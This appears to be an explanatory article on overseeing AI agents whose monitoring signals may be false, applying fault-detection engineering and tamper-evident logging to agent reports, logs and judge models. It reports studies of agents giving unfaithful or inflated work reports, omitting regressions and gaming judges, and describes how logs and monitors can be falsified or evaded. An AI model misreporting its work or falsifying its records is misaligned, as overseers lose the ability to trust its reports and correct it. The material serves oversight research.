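# Overseeing AI agents when the monitoring signals may be corrupted

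## What an overseer sees and how it can be false

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as editing files, running commands or booking flights, and other software carries them out. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight of an AI system as deliberate work to reduce its risks by monitoring what it does and intervening when necessary. Monitoring is difficult because people usually read records of what an agent did rather than watch it act, and those records can be wrong. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have dealt with false instrument readings for decades, and much of their vocabulary applies to AI agents, though some of it fits poorly.

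### One repair, six signals

Suppose a test fails in a company's software. A test is a short piece of code that runs part of the program and checks the result. An engineer tells a coding agent to fix whatever makes the test fail, and the agent later reports that it has done so and that the test now passes. The engineer is the overseer, the person (or in other cases the organisation) who must judge what the agent did and decide whether to let it continue. Six signals are relevant to that judgement.

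The agent writes two of these signals, its final report and its chain-of-thought. The chain-of-thought is the text that a reasoning model writes before its answer or next action.

The third is a log. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) describes a coding agent as reading files, writing and executing code, and calling command-line tools. But the language model inside the agent only produces text. The software around the model, called the harness, turns that text into commands and returns the results. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) assigns logging to the harness too, so the program that runs the commands also writes the step-by-step record of them.

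A second AI model, the judge model, reads this log and gives a verdict on the work. One reason to use a separate model is that agents judge their own work poorly. Anthropic reports in an engineering post on harness design that agents asked to evaluate their own work tend to praise it confidently, even when a human can see that it is mediocre.

The fifth signal is the test's exit code, the number a program returns to the operating system when it ends. Zero means success, and here a server outside the harness records the code. Finally, the overseer can rerun the test.

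The same signals appear in an evaluation, a test in which someone gives an AI system a task and grades the result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript of such a run from its outcome. A flight-booking agent may end its transcript with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

In the repair case, the true state is what the agent did to the code and whether the program now behaves as it should. All six signals are evidence about that state, including the rerun, which would also pass if the agent had weakened the test. This risk can be overstated. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a comparison of four coding agents, screened for cases where an agent's version of the code passed while the original tests failed, and found none, though it confirmed 13 reports that claimed too much.

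Of the signals an overseer sees, final reports have the best counts of unfaithful claims so far. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 work reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents with the records that preceded them, and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of the reports (37%). That figure includes claims that went beyond the evidence, even if they later proved true, so it is not a rate of outright falsehood. Agents seem to take a shortcut and report the job as done much less often. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave fourteen agent configurations small tasks with a tempting shortcut, and most never did this in 12 runs.

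An overseer can also reasonably give more weight to an agent's reports of failure than to its reports of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), which had coding agents build other agents, all nine reports that lacked support in the record were claims of completion. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure.

### Fault, error, failure

A signal is corrupted when it no longer shows what the overseer takes it to show, whatever the cause. To explain how this happens, it helps to distinguish failures, errors and faults, terms people often use interchangeably. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which a service deviates from correct service, an error as the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault as the judged or supposed cause of the error.

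One case in Yang and colleagues' study includes a fault, an error and a failure. The fault was a filter that an agent applied to the output of Biome, a tool that checks code for formatting and style problems. The filter kept only lines with the word "Checked", so it let through a summary line with a count of 236 files but would have dropped any reports of problems. That incomplete record was the error. The failure was the agent's report to the user, which said "All clean" although later validation found a formatting error. If Biome had found no problems, the same filter would have done no harm and probably nobody would have noticed it. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault in that condition dormant.

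They also describe how failures spread between components. When one component depends on another, a failure in the second reaches the first as a fault. For example, if the harness drops the log line showing that a test failed, the judge model can reason correctly about the log and still return the wrong verdict.

Control engineers use "error" and "failure" differently. The International Federation of Automatic Control's *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management* defines an error as a deviation between a measured or computed value and the true one, and a failure as a permanent loss of the ability to perform a function. By these definitions, a log with one false line contains an error but has not failed. The computing usage fits oversight better, especially because one false line can be enough for an overseer to accept bad work.

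### Four causes of corruption

The simplest cause of a false signal is accident. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for evaluating agents, found that a task could ask for a script without specifying a file path, even though the grading tests required a particular one. Anthropic's guide to evaluations points out that an agent could write a good script and still fail such a task.

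Training can corrupt a signal without anyone intending it. Yang and colleagues describe Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that simulates an agent's environment by predicting what the agent's tools would return. It learned to insert assurances of success into those predictions, and the judge's scores rose without the predictions becoming more accurate.

An outside party may also interfere. Avižienis and colleagues count intruders, including hackers, corrupt insiders and malicious software, as part of a system's environment. In the repair case, an intruder with access to the log server could change the entry for the test run. IFAC's technical committee on fault diagnosis now includes cyber-attacks as well as faults in its scope.

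Finally, the overseen agent may be the cause. *AgentSWE* describes a run in which the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported that two tasks had stayed at zero in every round. Its own development record had one of them at 36 and 22. The report also left out four regressions that the agent had recorded for the version it delivered. The record cannot settle whether anything like intent lay behind this. It does not have to, since the practical difficulty is that the party under assessment wrote the account. (This cause overlaps with training, which may well be why some agents write rosier reports than their work supports.)

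The cause matters because it affects whether false signals agree with each other. According to Avižienis and colleagues, independent faults usually produce distinct errors, while faults with a common cause generally produce similar ones. For example, if the log and the externally recorded exit code are each wrong about the test in 1 run out of 20, for unrelated reasons, both are wrong together in 1 run out of 400. In nearly 1 run out of 10, exactly one is wrong and the overseer can see that they disagree. But if a single party controls both records and wants the test to appear to pass, both are wrong and match whenever that party acts, so the 1-in-400 figure no longer applies.

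False signals can match even when nobody intended to deceive. Independent faults sometimes produce similar errors, especially omissions. For example, two logs that drop the same lines will look alike where those lines are missing. If the agent misread the test output early on, its chain-of-thought and its final report will probably contain the same mistake. Deliberately falsified signals can also differ, because the writer can show different things to different observers, which is a kind of Byzantine fault.

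Readers therefore need to know the assumptions behind reliability figures for agents. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) adapts measures from safety-critical engineering to AI agents, and covers natural variation and incidental faults but not attacks. That limit is sensible for what the paper measures, but it means the figures give little guidance about a signal that somebody has a reason to falsify.

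### Detection, isolation and recovery

Suppose the log shows the test passing, but the test fails when the overseer reruns it. Control engineers would look for a residual, a measured mismatch between what a signal shows and what it should show. Detection is noticing the mismatch, which suggests that at least one signal is wrong. Isolation is finding out which one. The log may describe an earlier version of the code, or the overseer's machine may lack a library that the test needs. The test may also pass on some runs and fail on others with no change in the code. In that case both records are accurate, and neither shows whether the repair worked.

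Avižienis and colleagues define recovery as handling the error and then the fault. The overseer might restore the last good version of the code, then correct the harness so that the problem does not recur. Other work that the overseer accepted based on the same log also needs to be rechecked.

A method for catching false signals can flag a sound signal (a false alarm) or let a false one through (a missed detection). Yang and colleagues measured both errors for FaithDetector, a checker they built on the model GPT-6 Astra to compare an agent's claims with its records. They tested it on 2,356 claims and compared it with the same model given only a one-line request to find unfaithful claims.

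| Method | Share of unfaithful claims missed | Share of alarms that were false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FaithDetector | 13% | 9% |
| One-line request | 40% | 21% |

One of FaithDetector's false alarms concerned an installation command that normally creates a certain file. The file had been absent, the command succeeded, and the agent reported that the command had generated it. FaithDetector flagged the report because no later step had confirmed that the file existed. The researchers counted this as a mistake, though a stricter overseer might have flagged the report too. A bigger limitation is that the method checks reports against the records, so a false report that matches a false log would pass.

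### The valve light at Three Mile Island

An instrument can also mislead while working exactly as designed. On 28 March 1979, at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, a relief valve opened to let off pressure in the reactor's cooling system and then stuck open. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, instruments in the control room indicated that it was closed. Cooling water escaped for over two hours, and the operators did not heed other signs of the leak. Worried that the system was filling up with water, they cut the emergency supply from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, and the reactor core was severely damaged.

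The President's Commission on the accident found that the valve's indicator light showed only that the control system had sent a signal to close the valve, not the valve's actual position. The light was added as a remedy after the valve had stuck open in an incident a year earlier. It was not broken, so a check of the bulb and wiring would have found nothing wrong. In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, this is a specification fault, because the light met its specification, which left out what the operators needed to know.

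In a similar software case from Yang and colleagues, an agent pushed a fix and reported that the production service was "deployed and healthy". The health check result was genuine, but it was for an older version of the code, and the new version had not started. Passing tests can also mislead. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) examined work submitted by ten models and found that 59% of the failures came after the local tests had passed.

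Statistics can also mislead an overseer. Gunsilius and colleagues gave four agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported statistically significant results between 54% and 98% of the time, compared with the 5% allowed by the conventional threshold. A p-value that would be correct for an analysis chosen in advance can be wrong as a measure of evidence if the agent chose the analysis by looking at the data.

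Each signal in the repair case has a gap of this kind, even when nothing is broken:

| Signal | What it records | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final report | What the agent wrote about its work | Whether the work happened as described |
| Chain-of-thought | What the model wrote before acting | Whether that text reflects the computation behind the action |
| Harness's log | The commands and outputs that the harness captured | What happened outside the harness |
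| Judge model's verdict | Another model's assessment of the log | Whether the log is true |
| Exit code | How the test process ended | Which version of the code and the test ran |
| Overseer's rerun | How the test ends on the overseer's machine | Whether the test covers what the program must do |

To tell that a signal is unreliable, an overseer has to rely on other signals. At Three Mile Island, there was evidence that a signal was wrong, but more than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones.

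The other question is how much redundancy is enough, which depends on which signals might be false at the same time. Plant licensing before the accident had concentrated on single failures, and the operators had no training for two systems failing independently. An overseer who counts six signals in the repair case may be making a similar assumption that signals fail one at a time, since four of them come from the agent or pass through its harness.

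## Finding contradictions between signals

An overseer can notice that two signals contradict each other without knowing what the agent did. Engineers use two methods to expose such contradictions. Hardware redundancy means installing several copies of an instrument, such as three airspeed sensors, and comparing their readings. Analytic redundancy means checking different instruments against each other through a relation that their readings must satisfy. For example, acceleration is the rate at which velocity changes, so an engineer can check an accelerometer against a velocity sensor.

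An extra sensor whose reading is related to those of several others can be more useful than a copy of one of them. Beard (1971), in *Failure Accommodation in Linear Systems Through Self-Reorganization*, gives the example of three gyroscopes at right angles, each measuring rotation about its own axis. A fourth gyroscope aligned with one of them can replace only that one. If engineers tilt the fourth so that it picks up some rotation about all three axes, it can replace any one of them. It also provides a check on all three, since its reading should equal a fixed combination of theirs, though this arrangement requires more calculation.

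Much of the early theory came from MIT. Beard's thesis there described detection filters that compare a system with a model of it and produce error signals, or residuals, that indicate where a failure lies. Jones developed the filters further in a 1973 MIT thesis, and Alan Willsky's *A survey of design methods for failure detection in dynamic systems* (1976) covered the methods then available. In *Analytical redundancy and the design of robust failure detection systems* (1984), Chow and Willsky split the problem into generating residuals and interpreting them. They argued that robust detection depends on generating robust residuals.

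Copies still have the advantage that engineers can calculate their combined reliability from the known failure rates of the parts, as Hu and Seiler point out in their work on certifying aircraft systems. With analytic redundancy, the reliability also depends on the detection algorithm.

### The parity method

Suppose an overseer wants to know how many tests failed in one run, and three signals give a number: the agent's final report, the harness's log and the outside server. Leaving noise aside, the readings are

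$$y = Cx + f$$

where $x$ is the true state (here a single number), $y$ is the list of readings, $C$ describes what the readings would be if every signal were sound, and $f$ is the list of errors. The overseer has $y$ and knows $C$, but doesn't know $x$ or $f$.

The parity method gets rid of $x$. Choose a matrix $V$ such that $VC = 0$, and multiply the readings by it:

$$r = Vy = VCx + Vf = Vf$$

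The residual $r$ now depends only on the errors. Each row of $V$ is a parity relation, meaning a combination of readings that comes to zero when nothing is wrong. For three readings of one number, a suitable choice is

$$C = \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\\1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad V = \begin{pmatrix}1 & -1 & 0\\ 0 & 1 & -1\end{pmatrix}$$

So the residual has two parts, the report minus the log and the log minus the server.

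| What happened | Report, log, server | Residual |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four tests failed, all signals sound | 4, 4, 4 | 0, 0 |
| Four tests failed, report false | 0, 4, 4 | −4, 0 |
| Four tests failed, report and log false | 0, 0, 4 | 0, −4 |
| No test failed, server false | 0, 0, 4 | 0, −4 |
| Four tests failed, all signals false | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If forty tests had failed and all the signals were sound, the residual would still be zero. A false report changes it to −4, 0, so the overseer knows that something is wrong. In the two cases with readings of 0, 0, 4, the overseer can see a contradiction but can't tell whether the server is wrong or the other two signals are.

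The number of independent relations is the number of signals minus the number of unknowns, which here is three minus one, or two. If every signal concerned a different unknown, there would be no relations to check, however many signals there were.

### Faults that satisfy every relation

In the last case in the table, all three signals are false and the residual is zero. This could easily happen by accident. For example, the program that runs the tests might skip the file with the four failing ones, and the report, the log and the server would all take their number from that program.

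A fault is undetectable in this way whenever $Vf = 0$. If $V$ contains all the independent relations, that happens exactly when $f = Cz$ for some $z$. The readings are then $y = C(x + z)$, which is what sound signals would show if the true state were $x + z$. Errors are therefore undetectable if together they match some other state. A lower threshold or a better algorithm doesn't help, because the readings are identical in both cases.

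A fourth copy of the number would not help either if it came from the same program, but checking a different kind of relation might. For example, the numbers of tests that passed, failed and were deliberately skipped should add up to the number of tests in the repository. If the repository has 120 tests and the results cover only 116, four are missing, even though every signal shows zero failures. Finding one new relation is often more useful to an overseer than adding several copies of a signal.

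### Thresholds, delay and false alarms

Some faults produce a mismatch only briefly. Chow (1980), in *Failure Detection System Design Methodology*, shows this with the residual

$$r(k) = v(k) - v(k-1) - T\,a(k-1)$$

which compares the change in measured velocity $v$ over a time step $T$ with the measured acceleration $a$. Suppose that the velocity sensor starts reading 2 metres per second too high. The residual is 2 at that step. At the next step both velocity readings contain the same error, so it cancels and the residual returns to zero. If nobody noticed the mismatch at the time, this residual will give no further sign of the fault.

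The alternative is to start from one velocity reading, add up the accelerations from then on, and compare the total with the sensor's later readings. The mismatch then persists, but small accelerometer errors also accumulate. The same choice arises when comparing a log of model calls with the provider's bill. If the log misses 40 calls on Tuesday, comparing daily counts shows the gap only on Tuesday, while comparing running totals for the month still shows it on Friday.

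Because instruments are noisy, residuals are rarely exactly zero, and someone has to decide how large a mismatch should raise an alarm. A fixed threshold on each reading is simple but works poorly for small errors that persist. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up the evidence instead:

$$S_n = \max(0,\; S_{n-1} + z_n - k)$$

Here $z_n$ is the latest residual, measured in standard deviations of its normal noise, and $k$ is an allowance subtracted at every reading. The alarm goes off when $S_n$ reaches a threshold $h$. According to the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, people generally set $k$ to half the shift they want to detect quickly.

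If $k = 1/2$, $h = 5$ and the average residual rises by one standard deviation, the sum grows by about half a unit per reading and reaches 5 after roughly 10 readings. A rule that tests each reading separately against a limit of three standard deviations takes about 44 readings to detect the same rise.

Without the floor at zero in the formula, a long healthy period would push the sum far below zero, and a later fault would have to bring it all the way back up before the alarm went off. *Detection of Abrupt Changes in Dynamic Systems* (Willsky, 1984) describes a similar problem with a method that keeps a running probability for each of several hypotheses about a system. If a hypothesis has been wrong for a long time, its probability is so close to zero that the method responds very slowly when the hypothesis becomes true. The usual remedy was to set a minimum probability, somewhere between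 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000.

A lower threshold detects changes faster but raises more false alarms. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with simulated data in which the average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at reading 500, too little to see by eye. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM raised the alarm 60 readings after the change. A threshold of 1 would have detected the change sooner, but it would also have raised a false alarm at reading 112.

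They also give a limit that no method can beat. When false alarms have to be rare, the average delay is at least about

$$\frac{|\log \alpha|}{D}$$

where $\alpha$ is the rate of false alarms per reading and $D$ measures how different the readings look before and after the change. For normally distributed noise, $D$ is half the square of the shift in standard deviations. So if the shift is one standard deviation, making false alarms ten times rarer costs about 4.6 extra readings. If it is a quarter of a standard deviation, the same improvement costs about 74.

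Even a reasonable false-alarm rate can be a burden at scale. The CUSUM with $k = 1/2$ and $h = 5$, set to detect shifts in both directions, gives a false alarm about once in 465 readings. With one reading per step, a company whose agents take 100,000 steps a day would get more than 200 false alarms a day. The operators at Three Mile Island had a similar problem with too many alarms.

### Relations that hold by construction

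All of this assumes that the overseer knows accurately how the signals are related. Chow describes two relations between an aircraft's velocity and its acceleration. The kinematic relation holds by definition, because acceleration is the rate of change of velocity. The aerodynamic relation describes how the forces on the aircraft depend on its speed, which engineers know only from measurements and sometimes not very well. A large residual from the aerodynamic relation may just mean that the model of the aircraft is poor. Chow therefore recommends building residuals mainly on the relations that are known best, as Deckert and colleagues had done for aircraft sensors.

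An AI agent seems to have no such relations, since no equations of motion describe what a coding agent, for example, will do next. A control engineer could reasonably object that nothing predicts the agent's signals, so there are no residuals to compute.

I think this objection is right about the agent's behaviour and mostly wrong about its records.

 Many records have to agree because of the way the software works, whatever the agent decides to do. Such relations resemble the kinematic one, though each has innocent exceptions that an overseer needs to know about:

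| Relation | Innocent reason for a mismatch |
| --- | --- |
| If the agent reports that the tests pass, the exit code is zero | The report and the code refer to different runs |
| Every changed file appears in a logged tool call | A logged command, such as a code formatter, changed files without naming them |
| The provider bills for as many model calls as the log contains | The harness retried a call and logged it once |

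The residual can be a set as well as a number. For changed files, it is the set of files that differ from the original but appear in no logged call. Suppose the agent in the repair case changed two program files and the test, but the log contains only the edits to the program files. The residual is then the test file, which the overseer would most want to inspect. The comparison should run in both directions, since a logged edit that left no trace in the files is also a mismatch.

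Checking these relations requires no statistics. A file is either in the log or missing from it, so one mismatch is enough to justify a closer look. CUSUM's false-alarm rates, however, depend on healthy readings keeping the same distribution, and an agent's normal behaviour changes with its model, tools and task.

Two other premises apply less well to AI agents. Engineers can usually expect that a broken sensor won't produce errors of the form $f = Cz$, because that would take several errors that happen to fit together. But someone who wanted a failed test to look like a success would try to produce exactly such errors, so a relation is most useful when different parties write the records on each side of it. Beard also assumed that the computer comparing the readings was completely reliable. That assumption may fail if the harness both writes the log and checks it, so it is safer to run the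 check somewhere else.

Comparing signals cannot distinguish two agents that take the same actions and write the same words for different reasons, because every signal is identical. In the algebra, intent would be a part of $x$ whose column in $C$ is all zeros, so no choice of $V$ could recover it. An overseer can obtain signals about the quality of an agent's judgement, such as two judge models' opinions on whether a design was wise, and can notice when they differ. But no relation determines what a sound opinion would be, so agreement between them proves little.

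### A trial on agent telemetry

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, August 2026) tests both approaches on AI agents: predictions learned from past behaviour, and checks that hold by construction. It uses 2,823 recorded runs of agents on small or older models (two sizes of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash). Dubey introduced most of the faults deliberately, and so could measure how soon after a fault began the alarm went off.

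The learned monitor works from telemetry, the data that an agent gives off at each step. This includes a numerical summary of the text, the model's uncertainty about its words, and details such as which tool it called. After fitting on healthy runs only, the monitor predicts the telemetry of the next step. The prediction error is the residual, and a CUSUM accumulates it separately for each type of data. Dubey set the threshold so that 5% of healthy validation runs would trigger an alarm. At that setting, detection varied widely across nine sets of runs, not all of which contained every fault:

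| Fault | Share of faulty runs detected |
| --- | --- |
| The agent repeats itself in a loop | 48–100% |
| Tool errors set off further errors | 17–100% |
| The agent drifts from its goal | 66–86% in four of five sets |
| A tool returns garbled data | 5–50% |
| A search returns the wrong document | 0–20% |

The monitor was good at detecting faults that changed what the agent did, but bad at detecting faults that changed only the content the agent was working with. Adding measurements of the content of tool results raised overall detection of content faults from 28% to 59%.

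A monitor that accumulates evidence may also run out of time, because a run can end soon after a fault. On AFTraj-2K, a collection of agent runs from another project, the monitor caught 4.8% of failures at the 5% setting, about as many as flagging 5% of runs at random would catch. In 61% of those failures, the run ended within three steps of the fault. When at least nine steps remained after the fault, the monitor caught 51% of failures.

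Calibration was an even bigger problem. When Dubey calibrated the monitor on Qwen2.5 7B and used it on Llama 3.1 8B for matching tasks, it raised alarms on 75% of healthy runs and ranked runs no better than chance. Once recalibrated on the Llama runs, it ranked them well. As with Chow's aerodynamic relation, the residuals were large because the model of normal behaviour was wrong.

The checks that hold by construction did much better. One recomputes the total in an agent's answer from the tool results that the agent received. Another, the coverage check, confirms that the agent made every tool call the task required. Dubey compared them with the learned monitor on the same runs:

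| Method | Failures caught | False alarms on sound runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learned monitor | 54% | 11 of 63 |
| Checks without the coverage check | 60% | 0 of 63 |
| Checks with the coverage check | 96% | 0 of 63 |

Dubey had written the checks after looking at failures in these runs, so the comparison overstates how well they work. A fairer test used 120 later runs with the checks left unchanged. They caught 93% of failures and again raised no false alarms, this time on 64 sound runs. Zero false alarms in all 127 sound runs is still compatible with a true rate of about 2%. The tasks also suited the checks, because they included required tool calls and ended in a total that a program could recompute. A task such as redesigning a database would offer far fewer relations to check.

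Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as a judge, had different strengths from the learned monitor. It caught all 21 cases of goal drift but only 18% of cases in which the agent had received corrupted content, while the learned monitor caught all of the corrupted content cases in the same runs. That is a good reason to use both, at least for accidental faults like these.

Detecting failures can also help agents recover from them. Dubey rolled failed runs back to the last step where the agent had gathered facts, told the agent which check had failed, and let it continue. This fixed 45% of the failures, compared with 16% when the agent just tried again. Hints that included the recomputed figures fixed 36%, so the benefit did not seem to come from giving the agent the answer.

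Neither approach detects a wrong value that looks normal. If a tool returns a price of $40 when the real price is $60, the agent can still add up the total correctly and make every required call. The total will match the tool results, and all the checks will pass. To find the error, the overseer needs a source outside the run, such as the seller's price list.

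## When a log can be trusted

Most of the checks described so far compare the harness's log with something else, so an overseer needs to know how far to trust the log. A log has integrity if nobody has changed it since the harness wrote it. It is complete if it contains everything it should. It is true if the events it records happened.

These properties can fail separately. Suppose that in the repair case the test fails, the agent edits the test, and a second run passes. If an intruder later changes the first exit code in the log from 1 to 0, the log loses its integrity. If the harness never recorded the edit to the test, every line may be accurate and unchanged, yet the log is incomplete. If the harness wrote 0 when the first run ended with 1, the log was false from the beginning, and protecting it from changes only preserves the mistake. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*,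 points out a similar distinction in company auditing, where the international standard ISA 315 separates whether recorded events occurred from whether every event was recorded.

### Hash chains, Merkle trees and timestamps

Many agents' logs have little protection even against later changes. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) reports that most agents keep a plain log file that a malicious tool can overwrite.

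The standard remedy relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. Finding a second text with the same hash should be infeasible. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) uses hashes in three ways to protect an AI agent's log.

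In a hash chain, each log entry $e_i$ contains the hash of the entry before it, $H(e_{i-1})$. If someone changes the exit code in entry 2, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 3. Correcting entry 3 changes its hash, which then no longer matches the one stored in entry 4, and so on to the end of the log. But whoever controls the whole log can recompute every hash from entry 2 onwards and produce a valid chain. The chain therefore protects the log only if somebody else holds a copy of a later hash.

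A Merkle tree makes it practical to give somebody else such a copy. With eight entries, the recorder hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs to get four hashes, then two, then one, called the root. Changing any entry changes the root. To show an auditor that entry 5 belongs to the tree, the operator supplies that entry and three hashes: the hash of entry 6, the one that covers entries 7 and 8, and the one that covers entries 1 to 4. The auditor recomputes the root from these and compares it with the copy. For 1,024 entries, the proof needs only ten hashes, and the auditor doesn't have to read the rest of the log.

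The last step is to lodge the root with an outside party that notes the time. The recorder first links each batch of entries to the batch before it:

$$R_t = H(M_t \,\|\, R_{t-1})$$

Here $M_t$ is the Merkle root of batch $t$, and the double bar means the recorder joins the two strings before hashing them. The recorder then publishes the 32-byte $R_t$ on a public blockchain, which shows that the entries existed in exactly this form by that time. If someone later removes a whole batch, the next published value will not match the hash recomputed from the remaining batches.

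Bindschaedler and colleagues edited, deleted and swapped entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000. The hash chain alone revealed all the swaps and nine out of ten edits and deletions. It missed changes to the final entry, because no later entry contained its hash. With Merkle trees added, the recorder caught every change.

These protections cover only entries that already exist. Bindschaedler and colleagues say they do not aim for a complete log, since an action that bypasses the recorder leaves no entry to protect. They also warn that nobody can trust entries written after an intruder has taken over the machine. The intruder may also be able to rewrite earlier entries made since the recorder last published a root. If the recorder publishes a root every 100 events and the agent takes one action per second, that could be up to 100 seconds of history.

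### A valid seal on a false log

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the harness writes a false log. They added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding harness, then modified aider so that it left out the model's reply in 14 runs and, in 14 others, inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified on all 28 logs, as it was designed to, because nobody had changed them after the harness wrote them.

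Few overseers currently have a record they can check without trusting the agent framework. Dai and colleagues also examined the source code of sixteen frameworks, including Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands, and found that none kept one. Three kept an append-only log, to which the software only ever adds entries, but the framework wrote that log itself. The other thirteen did not keep even an append-only log.

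A language model made these judgements, citing a file and line for each. A model from another vendor also found no such record in any of the sixteen frameworks, and a search for files the first model might have missed did not change the result. Human annotators did not check the judgements about this property. They checked 33 of the first model's judgements about other properties and agreed with 26, one fewer than the researchers' minimum. The audit covers only frameworks with public source code. It describes what those frameworks provide, and an operator can add to that.

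### Whether readers notice

A careful reader might still notice something in an altered log that doesn't fit. Dai and colleagues tested this with 115 logs of coding runs, altering each in one place by removing, changing or adding an entry. They revised the alterations until a strong model, shown the original and the altered copy side by side, could not reliably tell which was altered. They then gave single logs to three models and to human annotators and asked whether each log had been altered.

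| Reader | Altered logs judged altered | Clean logs judged altered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human annotators, majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Claude Sonnet 5 has the best balance here between detections and false alarms, but its verdicts would still be hard to use where alterations are rare. If 1 log in 100 were altered, among 10,000 logs it would catch 49 of the 100 altered ones and flag 495 clean ones, so only about one alarm in eleven would be correct. Larger alterations were no easier for it to detect, with its detection rate staying between 44% and 53% from the smallest quarter of changes to the largest.

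Omissions were especially difficult to detect. When asked directly whether a log was faithful, Claude judged 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply to be unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest logs. DeepSeek rejected 8 of the 14 logs with a missing reply and 11 of 14 honest ones. Both models were much better at detecting invented sentences inserted into logs. Claude caught all 14, and DeepSeek caught 11 of them. However, when asked only what had happened in the run, Claude quoted the invented sentence as the agent's own report every time.

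The same models named the software fault in 74% to 91% of runs when they had the log, but in at most 17% when they had only the final code. So a judge model can be useful and usually right without being able to tell whether its evidence is sound.

The models also overestimated how strong that evidence was. Dai and colleagues asked them to quote the passages behind their answers and to label each as either the agent's own words or stronger evidence. Claude labeled about 87% of its quotations as stronger evidence, but 69% qualified under a mechanical check of who had written each passage. The two figures were 96% and 41% for Gemini, and 94% and 48% for DeepSeek. Even the mechanical check was lenient, because it counted tool output that the harness had copied into the log as stronger evidence.

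### A second record outside the harness

Every harness has to send requests to the model and act on files and programs. Dai and colleagues placed a second recorder at both points. It logs every model request and reply, every process that starts, and every file that changes. The harness cannot write to this second record, which they call the ledger.

A script then compares the ledger with the harness's log, entry by entry. If an entry is in the ledger but not in the log, the harness left it out. If an entry in the log has no match in the ledger, someone invented or changed it. The mismatches form a residual, like the set of unlogged file changes in the repair case.

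This comparison exposed all 28 false logs that had passed the hash-chain check. That was an easy test, because the researchers knew what they had falsified. An auditor has to apply rules written in advance to unseen logs. Dai and colleagues therefore fixed their rules and then collected 84 new runs, with three harnesses and a model from a third vendor, GPT-5.5. They altered copies of 66 of the logs, and the comparison detected 64 of the alterations: 29 of 30 omissions, 16 of 17 changed entries and all 19 invented ones.

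None of the 84 unaltered logs caused a false alarm, though with that many logs the true rate could still be as high as about 3.5%. All 199 unaltered logs that were compared with ledgers from the wrong runs failed, so the lack of false alarms was not simply due to lenient rules.

The result seems to depend heavily on preparation. Harnesses legitimately add some text of their own to a log, such as diagnostic messages, and the rules have to exempt it. In an earlier trial on 115 logs from another set of runs, the comparison caught 109 alterations but also flagged 37 of the 115 clean originals. After the researchers read those logs and extended the exemptions, it flagged only one of the originals. An operator who adopts this method will probably need a similar period of adjustment for each new harness.

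The comparison also found gaps that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sends three in one reply, the harness rejects the reply, asks for a single call, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. It also drops calls with arguments that it does not accept. Logs from the unmodified harness lacked tool calls in 19 of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5, yet all of them looked orderly and complete. (These were real omissions, so Dai and colleagues did not count them as false alarms.)

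How much this matters depends on what the overseer wants to know. The harness did not run the rejected calls, so the log could still be a complete record of the commands that ran. But it would be a poor record of what the model tried to do, and an overseer looking for attempts at something forbidden would need the missing entries. Of the 365 unaltered logs the researchers checked, 33 had gaps or additions that would mislead a reader, and nearly all of those 33 came from SWE-agent.

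The model's messages alone would be a sufficient second record if the harness always passed accurate results to the model. Dai and colleagues altered a harness to change failing test output to passing output before it reached the model or the log. The false result appeared in both the harness's log and the ledger's copy of the messages. In the parity method's terms, both readings had changed together, so the residual was zero. However, the environment side of the ledger also contained the test process's exit code. Checking this code exposed the false result in all 11 runs where there was a failing result to change, and produced no false alarms in 14 runs without interference.

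A model's claim can also be false even when both records report it accurately. If the model writes that all the tests pass, the ledger confirms that it wrote those words, but only the exit code is evidence about the tests. This may be why giving the model readers the ledger made little difference. On the main set of runs, it changed how often they named the fault by two points or less. Much of what they quoted from the ledger was the agent's own words. The researchers did not ask the readers to look for alterations when they had the ledger, so its effect on that task is unknown.

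The ledger covers only what passes through its two recording points, so the results depend on the harness having no other route to the model. The researchers enforced this in the GPT-5.5 runs by blocking every other network connection. The comparison also missed a few alterations. In another test, a model that knew the rules tried to add false entries. It found one gap, which the researchers closed with a one-line fix, and its next 50 attempts failed. All the runs were coding tasks that lasted at most seven minutes, in a sandbox with a single operator.

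### What it takes to check a claim

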